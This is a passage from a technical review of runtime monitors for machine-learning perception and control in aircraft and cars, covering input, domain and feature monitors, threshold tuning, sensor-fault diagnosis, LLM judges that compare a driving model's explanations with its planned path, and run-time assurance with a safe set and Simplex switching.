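Dario and colleagues used the simple version to compare one monitor of each kind on the landing system. They trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Each test image contained one runway, and the network had to draw a box around it. An answer counted as right only if the network drew no extra boxes and the overlap between its box and the true one was at least 70 percent of the area the two covered together.

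The domain monitor checked six numbers against fixed limits: the distance to the runway, two approach angles, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. It couldn't check the weather because the collection has no weather records.

The input monitor, which checked for unfamiliar images, measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of grey tones and amount of edges. It raised an alarm if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.

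The feature monitor was meant to catch wrong answers. It used activation boxes drawn around the network's internal values for correct detections.

Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. Dario and colleagues also report that it found 78.1 percent of the runways, which would imply errors on at least 21.9 percent. They don't explain the difference. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all 2,212 images, and the last two can be calculated from those three.

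| Monitors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Right answers rejected (availability cost) | Alarms that were justified | Accepted images still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Domain and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% | 19.5% |
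| Domain and feature | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| Input and feature | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all the images, and only about 24 percent of those rejections were justified. An aircraft that trusted every accepted image would still rely on a wrong answer 17.7 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent without monitors.

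If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20 percent of its alarms would be justified, because the perception system gets 20 percent of the images wrong. If it rejected 41 percent of the images, it would catch errors on 8.2 percent of all images, compared with 9.7 percent for the three real monitors. Most of the real monitors' safety gain therefore came simply from rejecting many images.

The feature monitor did best, with 38 percent of its alarms justified. The domain and input monitors, at 22 and 21 percent, were barely better than chance. Adding the input monitor to the other two raised the share of images rejected from 28 to 41 percent, but the error rate among the accepted images stayed at about 17.6 percent.

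Dario and colleagues note that combining the monitors yields nearly the sum of their separate gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. This evidence is weak, because gains add up in much the same way for any monitors whose alarms are unrelated, including random ones.

The domain row also shows that this network's errors had little to do with the approach path. The monitor rejected every image outside the path and accepted every image inside it. The network was wrong on 22 percent of the rejected images and 20 percent of the accepted ones. Certification rules might still require the system to reject images from outside the path, but doing so is unlikely to remove many errors.

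Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the three categories, and their 70 percent overlap rule is strict. Better monitors would presumably score higher. Dario and colleagues also judged each image separately, while an aircraft sees many images on each approach and could ignore a brief gap. They still conclude that monitors with this availability aren't good enough for safety-critical use.

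### The same monitors on damaged images

The ordinary test images contained little for the input monitor to detect, so Dario and colleagues damaged the same 2,212 images in five ways, at three levels of severity, and ran the input and feature monitors again. The domain monitor could not have reacted, because fog in the picture doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position. Four of the 15 results follow, again as shares of all images.

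| Damage | Wrong with no monitor | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: right answers rejected | Feature monitor: errors caught | Feature monitor: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heaviest noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Heaviest fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

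Under light noise, the input monitor rejected 99.8 percent of the images, although the network was still right on about two-thirds of them. It did much the same in the heaviest fog. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare. That argument is fair for a broken camera but weaker for fog, since a pilot may want help finding the runway when fog makes it hard to see.

The input monitor didn't react to every kind of unusual image. Under medium-severity frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 percent of the images, and the monitor missed about 85 percent of those errors. The blur apparently left the four measured properties too close to normal for the monitor to flag the images.

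The feature monitor, which had been the best of the three on ordinary images, missed about 94 percent of the errors under the heaviest noise. Only 36 percent of its alarms were justified, even though 82 percent of the network's answers were wrong, so random alarms would have been more accurate. This is probably because the monitor examines the internal values behind each box the network draws. If the noise hides the runway completely and the network draws no box, there may be no values to examine.

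Dario and colleagues recommend using the two in sequence, with the input monitor removing obviously damaged images and the feature monitor checking the rest. This makes sense for heavy noise, where each covers a case that the other handles badly. It does little for frosted blur, where the two together still missed 27.5 of the 38.6 percent at medium severity.

### Choosing the threshold

Some of these false alarms might come from a badly chosen threshold. A monitor's score can separate right answers from wrong ones quite well and still be useless if the threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC doesn't measure this problem because it averages over all possible thresholds.

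Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how engineers should set the threshold when they don't know what will go wrong. They tested each of 24 combinations of image collection, network and monitor against nine threats of the kind Guérin and colleagues used. For each test, they chose the threshold using one of four sets of images: familiar images only, familiar images plus the threat being tested, familiar images plus the other eight threats, or familiar images plus all nine threats.

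They began by picking the threshold with the highest F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught (recall, R) and the share of alarms that are justified (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected every image. If 60 percent of the answers in the tuning set are wrong, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6 and a respectable F1 of 0.75.

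One remedy was to balance the numbers of right and wrong answers before calculating F1. The other was to use the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of right answers that the monitor accepts, so a monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero and a g-mean of zero. Across 1,728 results, balanced F1 led to monitors that caught more errors, while the g-mean led to monitors that rejected fewer right answers.

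Thresholds were best when the threat was known in advance. Adding a broad mixture of other threats to the tuning data didn't make up for not knowing it. Some of those threats barely changed the images and others changed them greatly, so the scores for right and wrong answers spread out and overlapped. Even when the mixture included the coming threat, the other eight outweighed it. For engineers who don't know which threat to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone, using the g-mean.

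A monitor that has to be tuned for a particular threat is less useful for catching surprises. If engineers know the threat well enough to tune the monitor for it, they can usually add examples of it to the network's own training. Many published results come from monitors tuned on the same kind of threat that the test contains, so they probably overstate how well those monitors would handle something new.

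### Checking the conditions instead of the picture

A domain monitor avoids part of this problem because engineers can set its limits from the system's specification and check them with other sensors. It did little for the runway network but much more in a flight test by the German Aerospace Center, described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025).

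Torens and colleagues used a six-rotor drone as a stand-in for an air taxi. An onboard network looked for people on the landing site, with mannequins in their place. The researchers set the network's domain at altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second, and a camera angle within 10 degrees of straight down, all within a fenced-off area of the airfield. They based these limits on the available training images and engineering judgment.

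In October 2022, the drone made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images. Several flights deliberately broke the limits, with altitudes of 10 and 80 metres, speeds of 15 metres a second, and the camera tilted by 45 degrees. Torens and colleagues then labelled the 684 mannequins in 587 randomly chosen images by hand and compared the network's answers with those labels.

| Images | Detections that were real mannequins | Mannequins found |
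|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the domain | 96% | 87% |

The domain limits made a large difference here, probably because the flights outside them exceeded them by a wide margin. A person seen from 80 metres is only a few pixels across, and a camera tilted by 45 degrees gives a view that the training images may hardly have covered. Runway images taken from slightly outside the approach path were a much milder change. A domain monitor helps more when its limits lie near the point where the network starts to fail, which engineers have to find by testing.

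Even inside the domain, the network missed 13 percent of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues note that a hovering aircraft could check the site many times, at up to 15 images a second. Repeated checks would help if the misses were random, but not if the network kept missing the same person for the same reason. Torens and colleagues don't report what share of normal flying the monitor would reject, and they couldn't have got a realistic figure from these flights because they broke the limits on purpose.

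On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and variety of grey tones stayed roughly the same, but the amount of edges fell sharply. The highest edge value with the tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1, so any alarm level between the two would have separated the flights perfectly.

Dario and colleagues modelled their input monitor on this one, and their results suggest that milder blur is harder to catch. With the lightest out-of-focus blur, their monitor missed about 70 percent of the network's errors. At the two higher levels, it rejected every image and so caught every error.

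The flight test of the German monitor shows that filtering by domain improves the answers that remain. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot, so the test does not show that a drone can act on the alarm and land safely.

### Predicting the collision instead

Another approach is to predict whether the vehicle is about to do something dangerous, rather than check whether the network's input is unfamiliar. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, begin with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They trained a small network to control the cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, but the network still kept the pole up, so an unfamiliar-input detector would have raised false alarms.

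Their monitor takes the vehicle's last five positions and speeds and predicts the next five. It calculates a safety margin, ρ, as the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the minimum safe distance. Because the prediction may overestimate these distances, the monitor raises an alarm before ρ reaches zero, when it falls below a threshold C. The monitor keeps adjusting C based on its recent mistakes.

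The adjustment uses a method called adaptive conformal prediction. C is set so that a share δ of past predictions were too optimistic by more than C. After each step, δ changes by the rule

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)

where e is 1 if the latest prediction that can be checked was too optimistic by more than C, and 0 otherwise. Each such miss lowers δ by 0.0045, which makes C larger and the monitor more cautious. Each success raises δ by 0.0005. The two balance when one prediction in ten is a miss. Over a long run the miss rate must approach 10 percent, however strange the conditions become. The guarantee covers only the average, so the misses could still cluster in the few seconds that matter.

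Lin and colleagues also retrain the predictor on the cases it got badly wrong. In one test, a simulated model car drove round a corridor 1.5 metres wide with 5 of its 21 laser range readings missing. A monitor without the safety margin or retraining predicted 48 percent of the collisions. The margin raised this to 56 percent, and retraining raised it to 94 percent, with an average warning of 4.75 time steps out of a possible 5. About a quarter of the alarms were then false. In a second test, on a racetrack with five other vehicles, the full monitor predicted 98 percent of the collisions, but about 41 percent of its alarms were false.

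In the corridor test, most of the improvement came from retraining the monitor on examples of the same fault it was tested on, so the first time a car lost those five readings, the monitor would perform more like the 56 percent version.

A bigger limitation is that Lin and colleagues assume the monitor has error-free data on the map, the vehicle's state and the position of every obstacle. This is reasonable for checking a controller, but it excludes perception failures. In the heavy-rain braking test, for example, a monitor that relied on the network's distance estimate would have calculated the wrong safety margin. Predicting collisions can prevent needless alarms about unfamiliar but harmless inputs, but only if the monitor has a trustworthy source for the distance other than the network.

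### Looking for the runway inside the network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) return to the runway problem and check whether the network's internal values contain the information it needs to answer. Their network locates four reference points on the runway. It divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with a list of 384 numbers. People can rarely interpret these numbers individually, so Valentin and colleagues rewrite each list as a combination of at most eight patterns from a dictionary of 512. An algorithm builds the dictionary by searching for patterns that reproduce the original numbers well.

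Valentin and colleagues then sort the patterns into content and style. The images come from two simulators and two sources of satellite pictures, which show the same kind of scene in different colours and textures. A pattern that appears about equally often in all four probably represents something real, such as a runway edge, while one concentrated in one or two probably represents the look of those sources. They classify the half of the patterns with the most even rates across the four sources as content.

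By one measure, about 82 percent of the network's final calculation relied on content patterns. A less accurate network, with a typical error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, scored 80 percent, so the measure did not distinguish the better network from the worse one.

The monitor adds up evidence from the patterns present in an image:

probability that the network has what it needs = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ)

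Here aⱼ is 1 if pattern j is present and 0 if absent, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The constant b can't be positive and the weights βⱼ can't be negative, so the monitor rates an image as untrustworthy by default, and each pattern it detects can only raise the rating. The fitting procedure kept 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78 percent of them were content patterns. The monitor reached an AUROC of 96 percent.

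That score comes from a fairly easy test. The monitor had to distinguish images that contained the runway from images cropped so that all four of its corners lay outside the frame. Valentin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection, but they use the term for images with missing features, while Guérin and colleagues use it for inputs that the network gets wrong. The network can also be wrong when the runway is in view. The network's average error on test images that contained the runway was 4.4 pixels, and on a typical approach an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Valentin and colleagues didn't test whether the monitor would catch those errors.

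Unlike the other monitors in this section, this one lists the expected patterns it did not find when it raises an alarm, and an engineer can look at example patches for each pattern. For instance, if the missing patterns correspond to the runway's edges, the engineer has a first clue about what the network failed to detect.

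## From alarm to diagnosis: finding which part failed and why

Valentin and colleagues' monitor produces a list of missing runway patterns, which gives an engineer a clue about one network. Most vehicles carry several sensors and networks, so after an alarm somebody has to work out which of them is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island had conflicting readings but could not tell from them which part had failed. Engineers have tried to automate this diagnosis in several ways, and the oldest is to have the parts of the system check one another.

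### Comparing camera, radar and lidar

Suppose a car estimates the distance to an obstacle in three ways: with a camera and a perception network, with a radar, and with a lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. The obstacle is 20 metres away. A program compares each pair of estimates and marks the comparison as failed if the two differ by more than 2.5 metres.

If the camera's network puts the obstacle at 60 metres and radar and lidar both put it at 20, the two comparisons involving the camera fail and the radar–lidar comparison passes. A single fault can explain these results only if it is in the camera. The program looks for the smallest set of faults that fits all the results, so it correctly places the fault in the camera.

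Now suppose the camera and the lidar both wrongly put the obstacle at 60 metres. Their comparison passes, and both comparisons with the radar fail. A faulty radar would produce the same results, so the program rejects the radar, the only sensor that is right.

| What is wrong | Camera–radar | Camera–lidar | Radar–lidar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera |
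| Radar | Fail | Pass | Fail | Radar |
| Camera and lidar, with the same error | Fail | Pass | Fail | Radar |
| Camera and lidar, with different errors | Fail | Fail | Fail | Any two of the three |
| All three, with the same error | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |

The second and third rows contain identical results, so even a better program could not tell them apart without outside knowledge, such as a record of how often each sensor fails.

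### How many faults the pattern can identify

In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) calculate in advance how many faults a set of tests can identify. They borrow the mathematics from 1960s work on computers that test one another. Each unit is a point in a graph, and each test is an arrow from the testing unit to the unit it tests. The full list of passes and failures is called the syndrome. Working units give correct results, while a faulty unit's results can be anything.

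The graph is t-diagnosable if every possible syndrome identifies all the faulty units, as long as there are no more than t of them. With n units, this is true exactly when three conditions hold:

- n ≥ 2t + 1
- at least t other units test each unit
- for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units tests more than p units outside the group

The first condition requires correct units to outnumber faulty ones, so identifying one fault takes three units and identifying two takes five. The other conditions ensure that there are enough tests and that the tests aren't confined to small groups of units.

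The number of faults that can be identified depends on which units test each other, as well as on the number of units. For example, five units could be arranged in a ring, with each testing only the next. If unit 1 is faulty, unit 5's test of it fails. If unit 2 is also faulty, the only test of it comes from unit 1, which is unreliable, so that test may pass. Unit 2's test of unit 3 may pass too. The syndrome is then the same as if only unit 1 were faulty. The ring can therefore identify only one fault, although five units with more tests could identify two.

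This requirement is hard to meet in a car. Two sensors that agree on the same wrong distance can outvote a third, and ruling that out takes five separate ways of measuring the distance. The theorem also covers only the number of faults, not how likely they are to occur together. Two networks trained on similar images, for example, may well make the same mistake.

### Testing the idea in a driving simulator

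*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applied a broader version to Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has separate obstacle detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fourth module that merges their results. Each of the four outputs can be wrong in three ways: an obstacle is missing or invented, its position is off by more than 2.5 metres, or its class is wrong. Each of the six pairs of outputs has one test for each kind of error, which makes 18 tests. The monitor has to give 16 verdicts at a time, one for each of the 12 possible output errors and one for a possible fault in each of the four modules.

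The number of faults the monitor is guaranteed to identify depends on how good the tests are. The number is five if a test always fails when any output it compares is wrong, three if a test may pass when both outputs are wrong, and zero if it may pass when only one is wrong.

Antonante and colleagues used the last assumption for their own smallest-explanation method. It is realistic because their test for missing obstacles compares only the number of obstacles on each list. A camera detector that misses a pedestrian and reports a car that isn't there still has the right number.

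Since the guarantee disappears in practice, they also tried methods based on probability. The most accurate overall was a factor graph, which looks for the most likely combination of faults given the test results and how often each fault occurred in the training data. In their model of an unreliable test, each possible fault has a probability d of making the test fail when the fault is present, and a smaller probability a of doing so when it is absent:

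P(pass) = product of (1 − d) over the faults present × product of (1 − a) over the faults absent

With d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, a test that compares one wrong output with one right output passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent. When both outputs are wrong, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Under the formula, a pass is therefore strong evidence against a double fault. But if two networks missed the same pedestrian, the test would pass every time, so the formula is wrong in the same case where the three-sensor example failed.

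The simulated car drove through ten scenarios, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck in the lane, and two turkeys on the road. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds. The table gives results for 165 snapshots held out of training. The researchers compared their methods with two simple rules for handling a failed test. One rule marks both outputs as faulty, and the other marks only the one ranked less reliable in a fixed order, with radar at the top and camera at the bottom.

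| Method | All 16 verdicts | Verdicts on the four modules | Whether anything was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Mark the less reliable output | 92.4% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Mark both outputs | 84.8% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

An accuracy of 93.3 percent still means slightly more than one wrong verdict per snapshot. Most faults are absent most of the time, so high accuracy is fairly easy to reach. Antonante and colleagues also report that the factor graph found about 67 percent of the faults present, and 85 percent of the faults it flagged were real.

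The fixed ranking did nearly as well overall and better on the modules, so the elaborate method added little in this test. The factor graph was also the worst of the four at detecting failures, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues recommend a simple rule for detection and the factor graph for identifying the fault. The factor graph took less than a millisecond per snapshot, so speed is not an obstacle.

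They then ran a new scenario in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera's network did not, and the monitor correctly identified the camera as the source of the failure 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres a second, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But as the deer got closer, it left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and the lidar detector missed it too. The camera and lidar outputs now matched, both showing a clear road, so the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A fallback action that ended with the alarm could have let the car speed up again towards the deer.

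A person or a program could act on the diagnosis "the camera has missed an obstacle that the radar can see", for instance by relying on the radar. That diagnosis locates the fault but doesn't explain it. The monitor's only fault label for the camera module, "out-of-distribution sample", sounds like an explanation, but Antonante and colleagues applied it in their data whenever the camera's output was wrong, whatever the reason. The operator would get the same message whether the deer was an unfamiliar animal or was badly lit.

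### Rules about time and the odds of each cause

Knowing that a camera's lens is dirty is more useful than knowing only that something is wrong with the camera. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center tries to get closer to that kind of answer by listing likely causes in advance and checking for each one on board. To do this, He, Schumann and Yu combined SYSAI, which explores a system in simulation before it operates, with R2U2, which monitors it during operation (*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, 2022).

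*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) applies both methods to an uncrewed aircraft that taxis down a runway. A network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer.

Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions is impractical. SYSAI fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next run likely to be most informative, usually one near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The engineers then turn the boundaries into rules. One boundary, for example, encloses the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft stays within 40 feet of the centreline.

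SYSAI also showed that the network's success rate dropped sharply after 2 pm. The engineers looked at the images and found that the aircraft was casting a shadow on the runway. All the network's training images came from 9 am.

R2U2 checks the resulting rules against signals that it reads once a second. Many are in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Among the rules are:

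- the aircraft must not be near the right edge and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds
- the network's outputs must not stay frozen for long or jump suddenly
- the system may operate only between 9 am and 2.30 pm
- dirt must not block certain parts of the image for long

An earlier paper by He and Schumann, from 2023, explains a rule for switching to a different network that copes better with fuzzy images:

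active ∧ H[20 s] ¬(network 2 in use) ∧ time > 11:00 ∧ H[10 s] (fuzziness > θ)

H[10 s] means that a condition has been true for the last 10 seconds. The switch can happen if the taxiing system is active, network 2 has been off for at least 20 seconds, it is after 11 am, and the image has been too fuzzy for 10 seconds. The 10-second and 20-second requirements prevent the system from switching back and forth between networks.

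The choice of network can depend on the fault. In He and Schumann's simulations, one network did better overall but failed when dirt covered certain spots on the lens, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. If R2U2 finds dirt on one of those spots, it switches to the second network without a person having to interpret the diagnosis.

Several causes can break the same rule, and R2U2 can weigh them with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and their signs with a probability on each link. He and Schumann don't work through one for the runway, but the arithmetic is simple. Each cause gets the weight

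P(cause) × P(sign 1 | cause) × P(sign 2 | cause) × …

Suppose fog is present 5 percent of the time and a dirty lens 1 percent of the time, and either one makes the image fuzzy 90 percent of the time. Given a fuzzy image, fog is five times as likely as a dirty lens. Then the airport's visibility sensor shows clear air, which happens 5 percent of the time in fog and 95 percent of the time otherwise. The weights become 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00225 for fog and 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.00855 for a dirty lens. If these are the only candidates, the chance of a dirty lens is now 79 percent.

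An operator can use "probably a dirty lens" much more easily than a strangeness score of 14. But the diagnosis is only as good as the engineers' list of possible causes and the probabilities they assign. If condensation inside the camera isn't on the list, the monitor will assign its probability to fog or dirt instead.

It is hard to know how well the rules work together, because He and Schumann report no rates of false alarms or missed failures. Some rules also use a stand-in for the real cause. The 2.30 pm limit is there because of the shadow, but it also applies on cloudy afternoons, when there is no shadow.

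### Learning the conditions from simulation

Writing rules of this kind takes a lot of engineering judgment. VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, learns them from data instead. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used it on TaxiNet, a neural network for runway taxiing that Boeing built for DARPA's Assured Autonomy program.

A short program defined the possible conditions: any time from 6 am to 6 pm, six types of cloud, various amounts of rain, and a starting position up to 8 metres from the centreline, at an angle of up to 30 degrees. VerifAI drew combinations from these ranges and ran 500 simulations. The aircraft was supposed to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. Each moment of each run was labelled according to whether the aircraft mostly met this requirement over a 10-step period starting five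 steps later, so that the monitor would learn to warn of failures in advance.

An algorithm then learned a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the conditions that ends in "alert" or "no alert". Torfah and colleagues avoided using the camera image or the network's output because the monitor was supposed to check them. An engineer can follow the path through the tree to see which conditions led to an alert.

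The first tree used only the weather, the time and the starting position. Most of its alerts came between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, with far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. This pattern matches the shadow more closely than a fixed closing time does. Engineers had already found the same problem by hand, and adding images from those conditions to the network's training data largely fixed it. A readable condition can therefore help the people who build a system repair it.

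Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it. Long black skid marks covered the centreline there, and the tree had no information about them. Torfah and colleagues added skid-mark information from the last 10 time steps and learned a new tree. The new monitor raised an alert after the aircraft had spent 10 steps on the marks, and a simulated human driver steered it back to the centre. Once the aircraft was past the marks, TaxiNet took over again.

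The tree could not have pointed to skid marks before a person thought of them. In a simulator, their positions are known exactly. A real aircraft would need an up-to-date map of them or another sensor, because finding them with the same camera would make the monitor depend on the images it is meant to check. Torfah and colleagues acknowledge that a tree with many inputs may be more accurate but harder to read. They tuned the learning to reduce missed dangers by accepting more false alarms, but they don't report how many of either remained.

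A decision tree shows which conditions usually accompany failure, but a person still has to find the cause. The tree linked failures to clear afternoons, and someone had to look at the pictures to identify shadows as the cause. For an operator on the runway, knowing the condition may be enough, since taking over is the right response either way. A later paper, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, presents a way to learn monitors that predict when a system is about to leave its operational design domain, and uses counterexamples to improve them.

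### Comparing a driving model's reasons with its path

Some newer driving models produce their own explanations. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and outputs a path for the car to follow and a sentence about what the car should do, such as "slow down because the light is red." Such an explanation seems to be what an operator needs. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether a monitor could use these sentences by comparing them with the path.

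The researchers collected 150 pairs, each with one sentence and one path, from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. Each path covers the next 6.4 seconds, and the model makes a new plan 10 times a second. Before testing any monitor, they judged the sentences by hand. Fifty were unreliable, and 43 of those contained claims about the scene that were false or unsupported by the images. In one, the car was supposed to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 75 sentences about staying in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

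The path failed to carry out the manoeuvre stated in 26 of the 100 reliable sentences. Yu and colleagues built three monitors to detect these failures. The simplest uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to translate the sentence and the path into a fixed set of actions, then checks that they match. The other two pass the sentence and some numbers about the path to an AI model, which scores the match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

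One of these two monitors gives the judge only the car's positions and speeds. The other, which Yu and colleagues call lane-aware, also gives it the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which matters on bends. In one case, the sentence called for a small move to the left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The road was bending right, and the car had moved left relative to the lane, as stated.

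| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Positions only | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 27.2 s |
| Positions only | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 2.9 s |
| Positions only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not timed |
| Positions only | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.09 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
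| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not timed |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The rules are fast but miss almost two-thirds of the mismatches. Lane information reduced false alarms for every judge, and the small Qwen model with lane information did better overall than Claude Opus 5.5 without it.

A new plan arrives every 0.1 seconds, and the language models are much too slow to check each one. DeepSeek takes 3.75 seconds to reach a verdict, by which time more than half of the 6.4-second path has passed. Jev, which picks one of the five scores directly instead of writing text, almost keeps up, but with lane information it raised false alarms on 30 percent of the matching pairs. Yu and colleagues note that successive plans overlap, so they may not all need checking. In a test with the lane-aware Qwen monitor, requiring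 two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were justified from 58 to 88 percent but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 percent.

A mismatch is some evidence of danger. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching paths. The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatched paths with every judge. But even with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, which accounted for most of its 25 alarms.

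A judge's score can come with a written reason, which seems closer to a diagnosis than a bare number. In one case, Qwen's reason was that speeding up from 9.26 to 10.21 metres a second conflicted with keeping a distance from the car ahead, but the human reviewers considered the path consistent and safe. The judge had no data on the gap between the cars, so its reason was a guess based on the speed.

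Even a correct alarm shows only that the sentence and the path conflict, not which one is wrong. In the tests, people had already removed the unreliable sentences by hand, which wouldn't happen in a car on the road. This monitor is also poorly suited to perception failures. If the model mistakes a red light for a green one, its sentence will probably be "continue because the light is green" and its path will cross the junction. The two match, so there is no alarm, and the operator gets a clear but wrong explanation.

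## Run-time assurance: overriding a controller without diagnosing it

In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted program checks whether the vehicle is about to enter a state in which it could no longer avoid an accident, and if so, overrides the controller. Unlike the methods in the previous section, this approach doesn't involve trying to find out what has gone wrong. The override is the same whether the controller is a neural network misled by glare, a network working through a dirty lens, or a pilot who has passed out.

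Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe run-time assurance as always having a plan B. Engineers put most of their verification effort into plan B and the rule for switching to it, which are usually much simpler than the network. They can then retrain or replace the network without repeating that work.

### The safe set

Engineers first have to define "safe" in terms of the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. The safe set contains only the states from which the vehicle can still avoid a crash, now and later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't crashed yet, but its state is outside the safe set because no controller can save it.

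For a car heading straight at a wall, the safe set depends on the distance to the wall d, the speed v and the hardest possible braking b. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so its safety margin is

h = d − v²/(2b)

and it is in the safe set as long as h ≥ 0. With v = 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and b = 8 metres a second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the wall its margin is 35 metres, and at 25 metres its margin is zero. Under full braking, the distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant. A car that starts braking with a margin of zero or more will therefore stop in time.

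The braking limit matters as much as the distance. If a wet road reduces b to 5, the stopping distance grows to 40 metres, and a program with b still set to 8 will brake too late.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture is the oldest form of run-time assurance. An untrusted controller normally drives, a trusted controller can do little except keep the vehicle safe, and a switch changes between them. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, says that Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998 and that Sha summed up the idea in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity.

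At each check, the program calculates the state the vehicle would reach by the next check if it followed the untrusted controller's command. The command goes through if that state is in the safe set; otherwise, the switch hands control to the trusted controller.

Suppose the untrusted controller keeps the car at 20 metres a second and the program checks 20 times a second, so the car covers one metre between checks. If the car is 30 metres from the wall, it would be 29 metres away at the next check, which is still safe. Once the distance falls below 26 metres, the car would be less than 25 metres away at the next check, so the trusted controller applies the brakes fully. The car stops up to a metre short of the wall.

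A more obvious rule is to simulate the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switch to the trusted controller if the simulation ends in a crash. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this rule is popular but doesn't guarantee safety. If the simulation looks one second ahead, it predicts a collision only when the car is 20 metres from the wall. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 32 km/h. The switch has to happen at the edge of the safe set, while the trusted controller can still recover.

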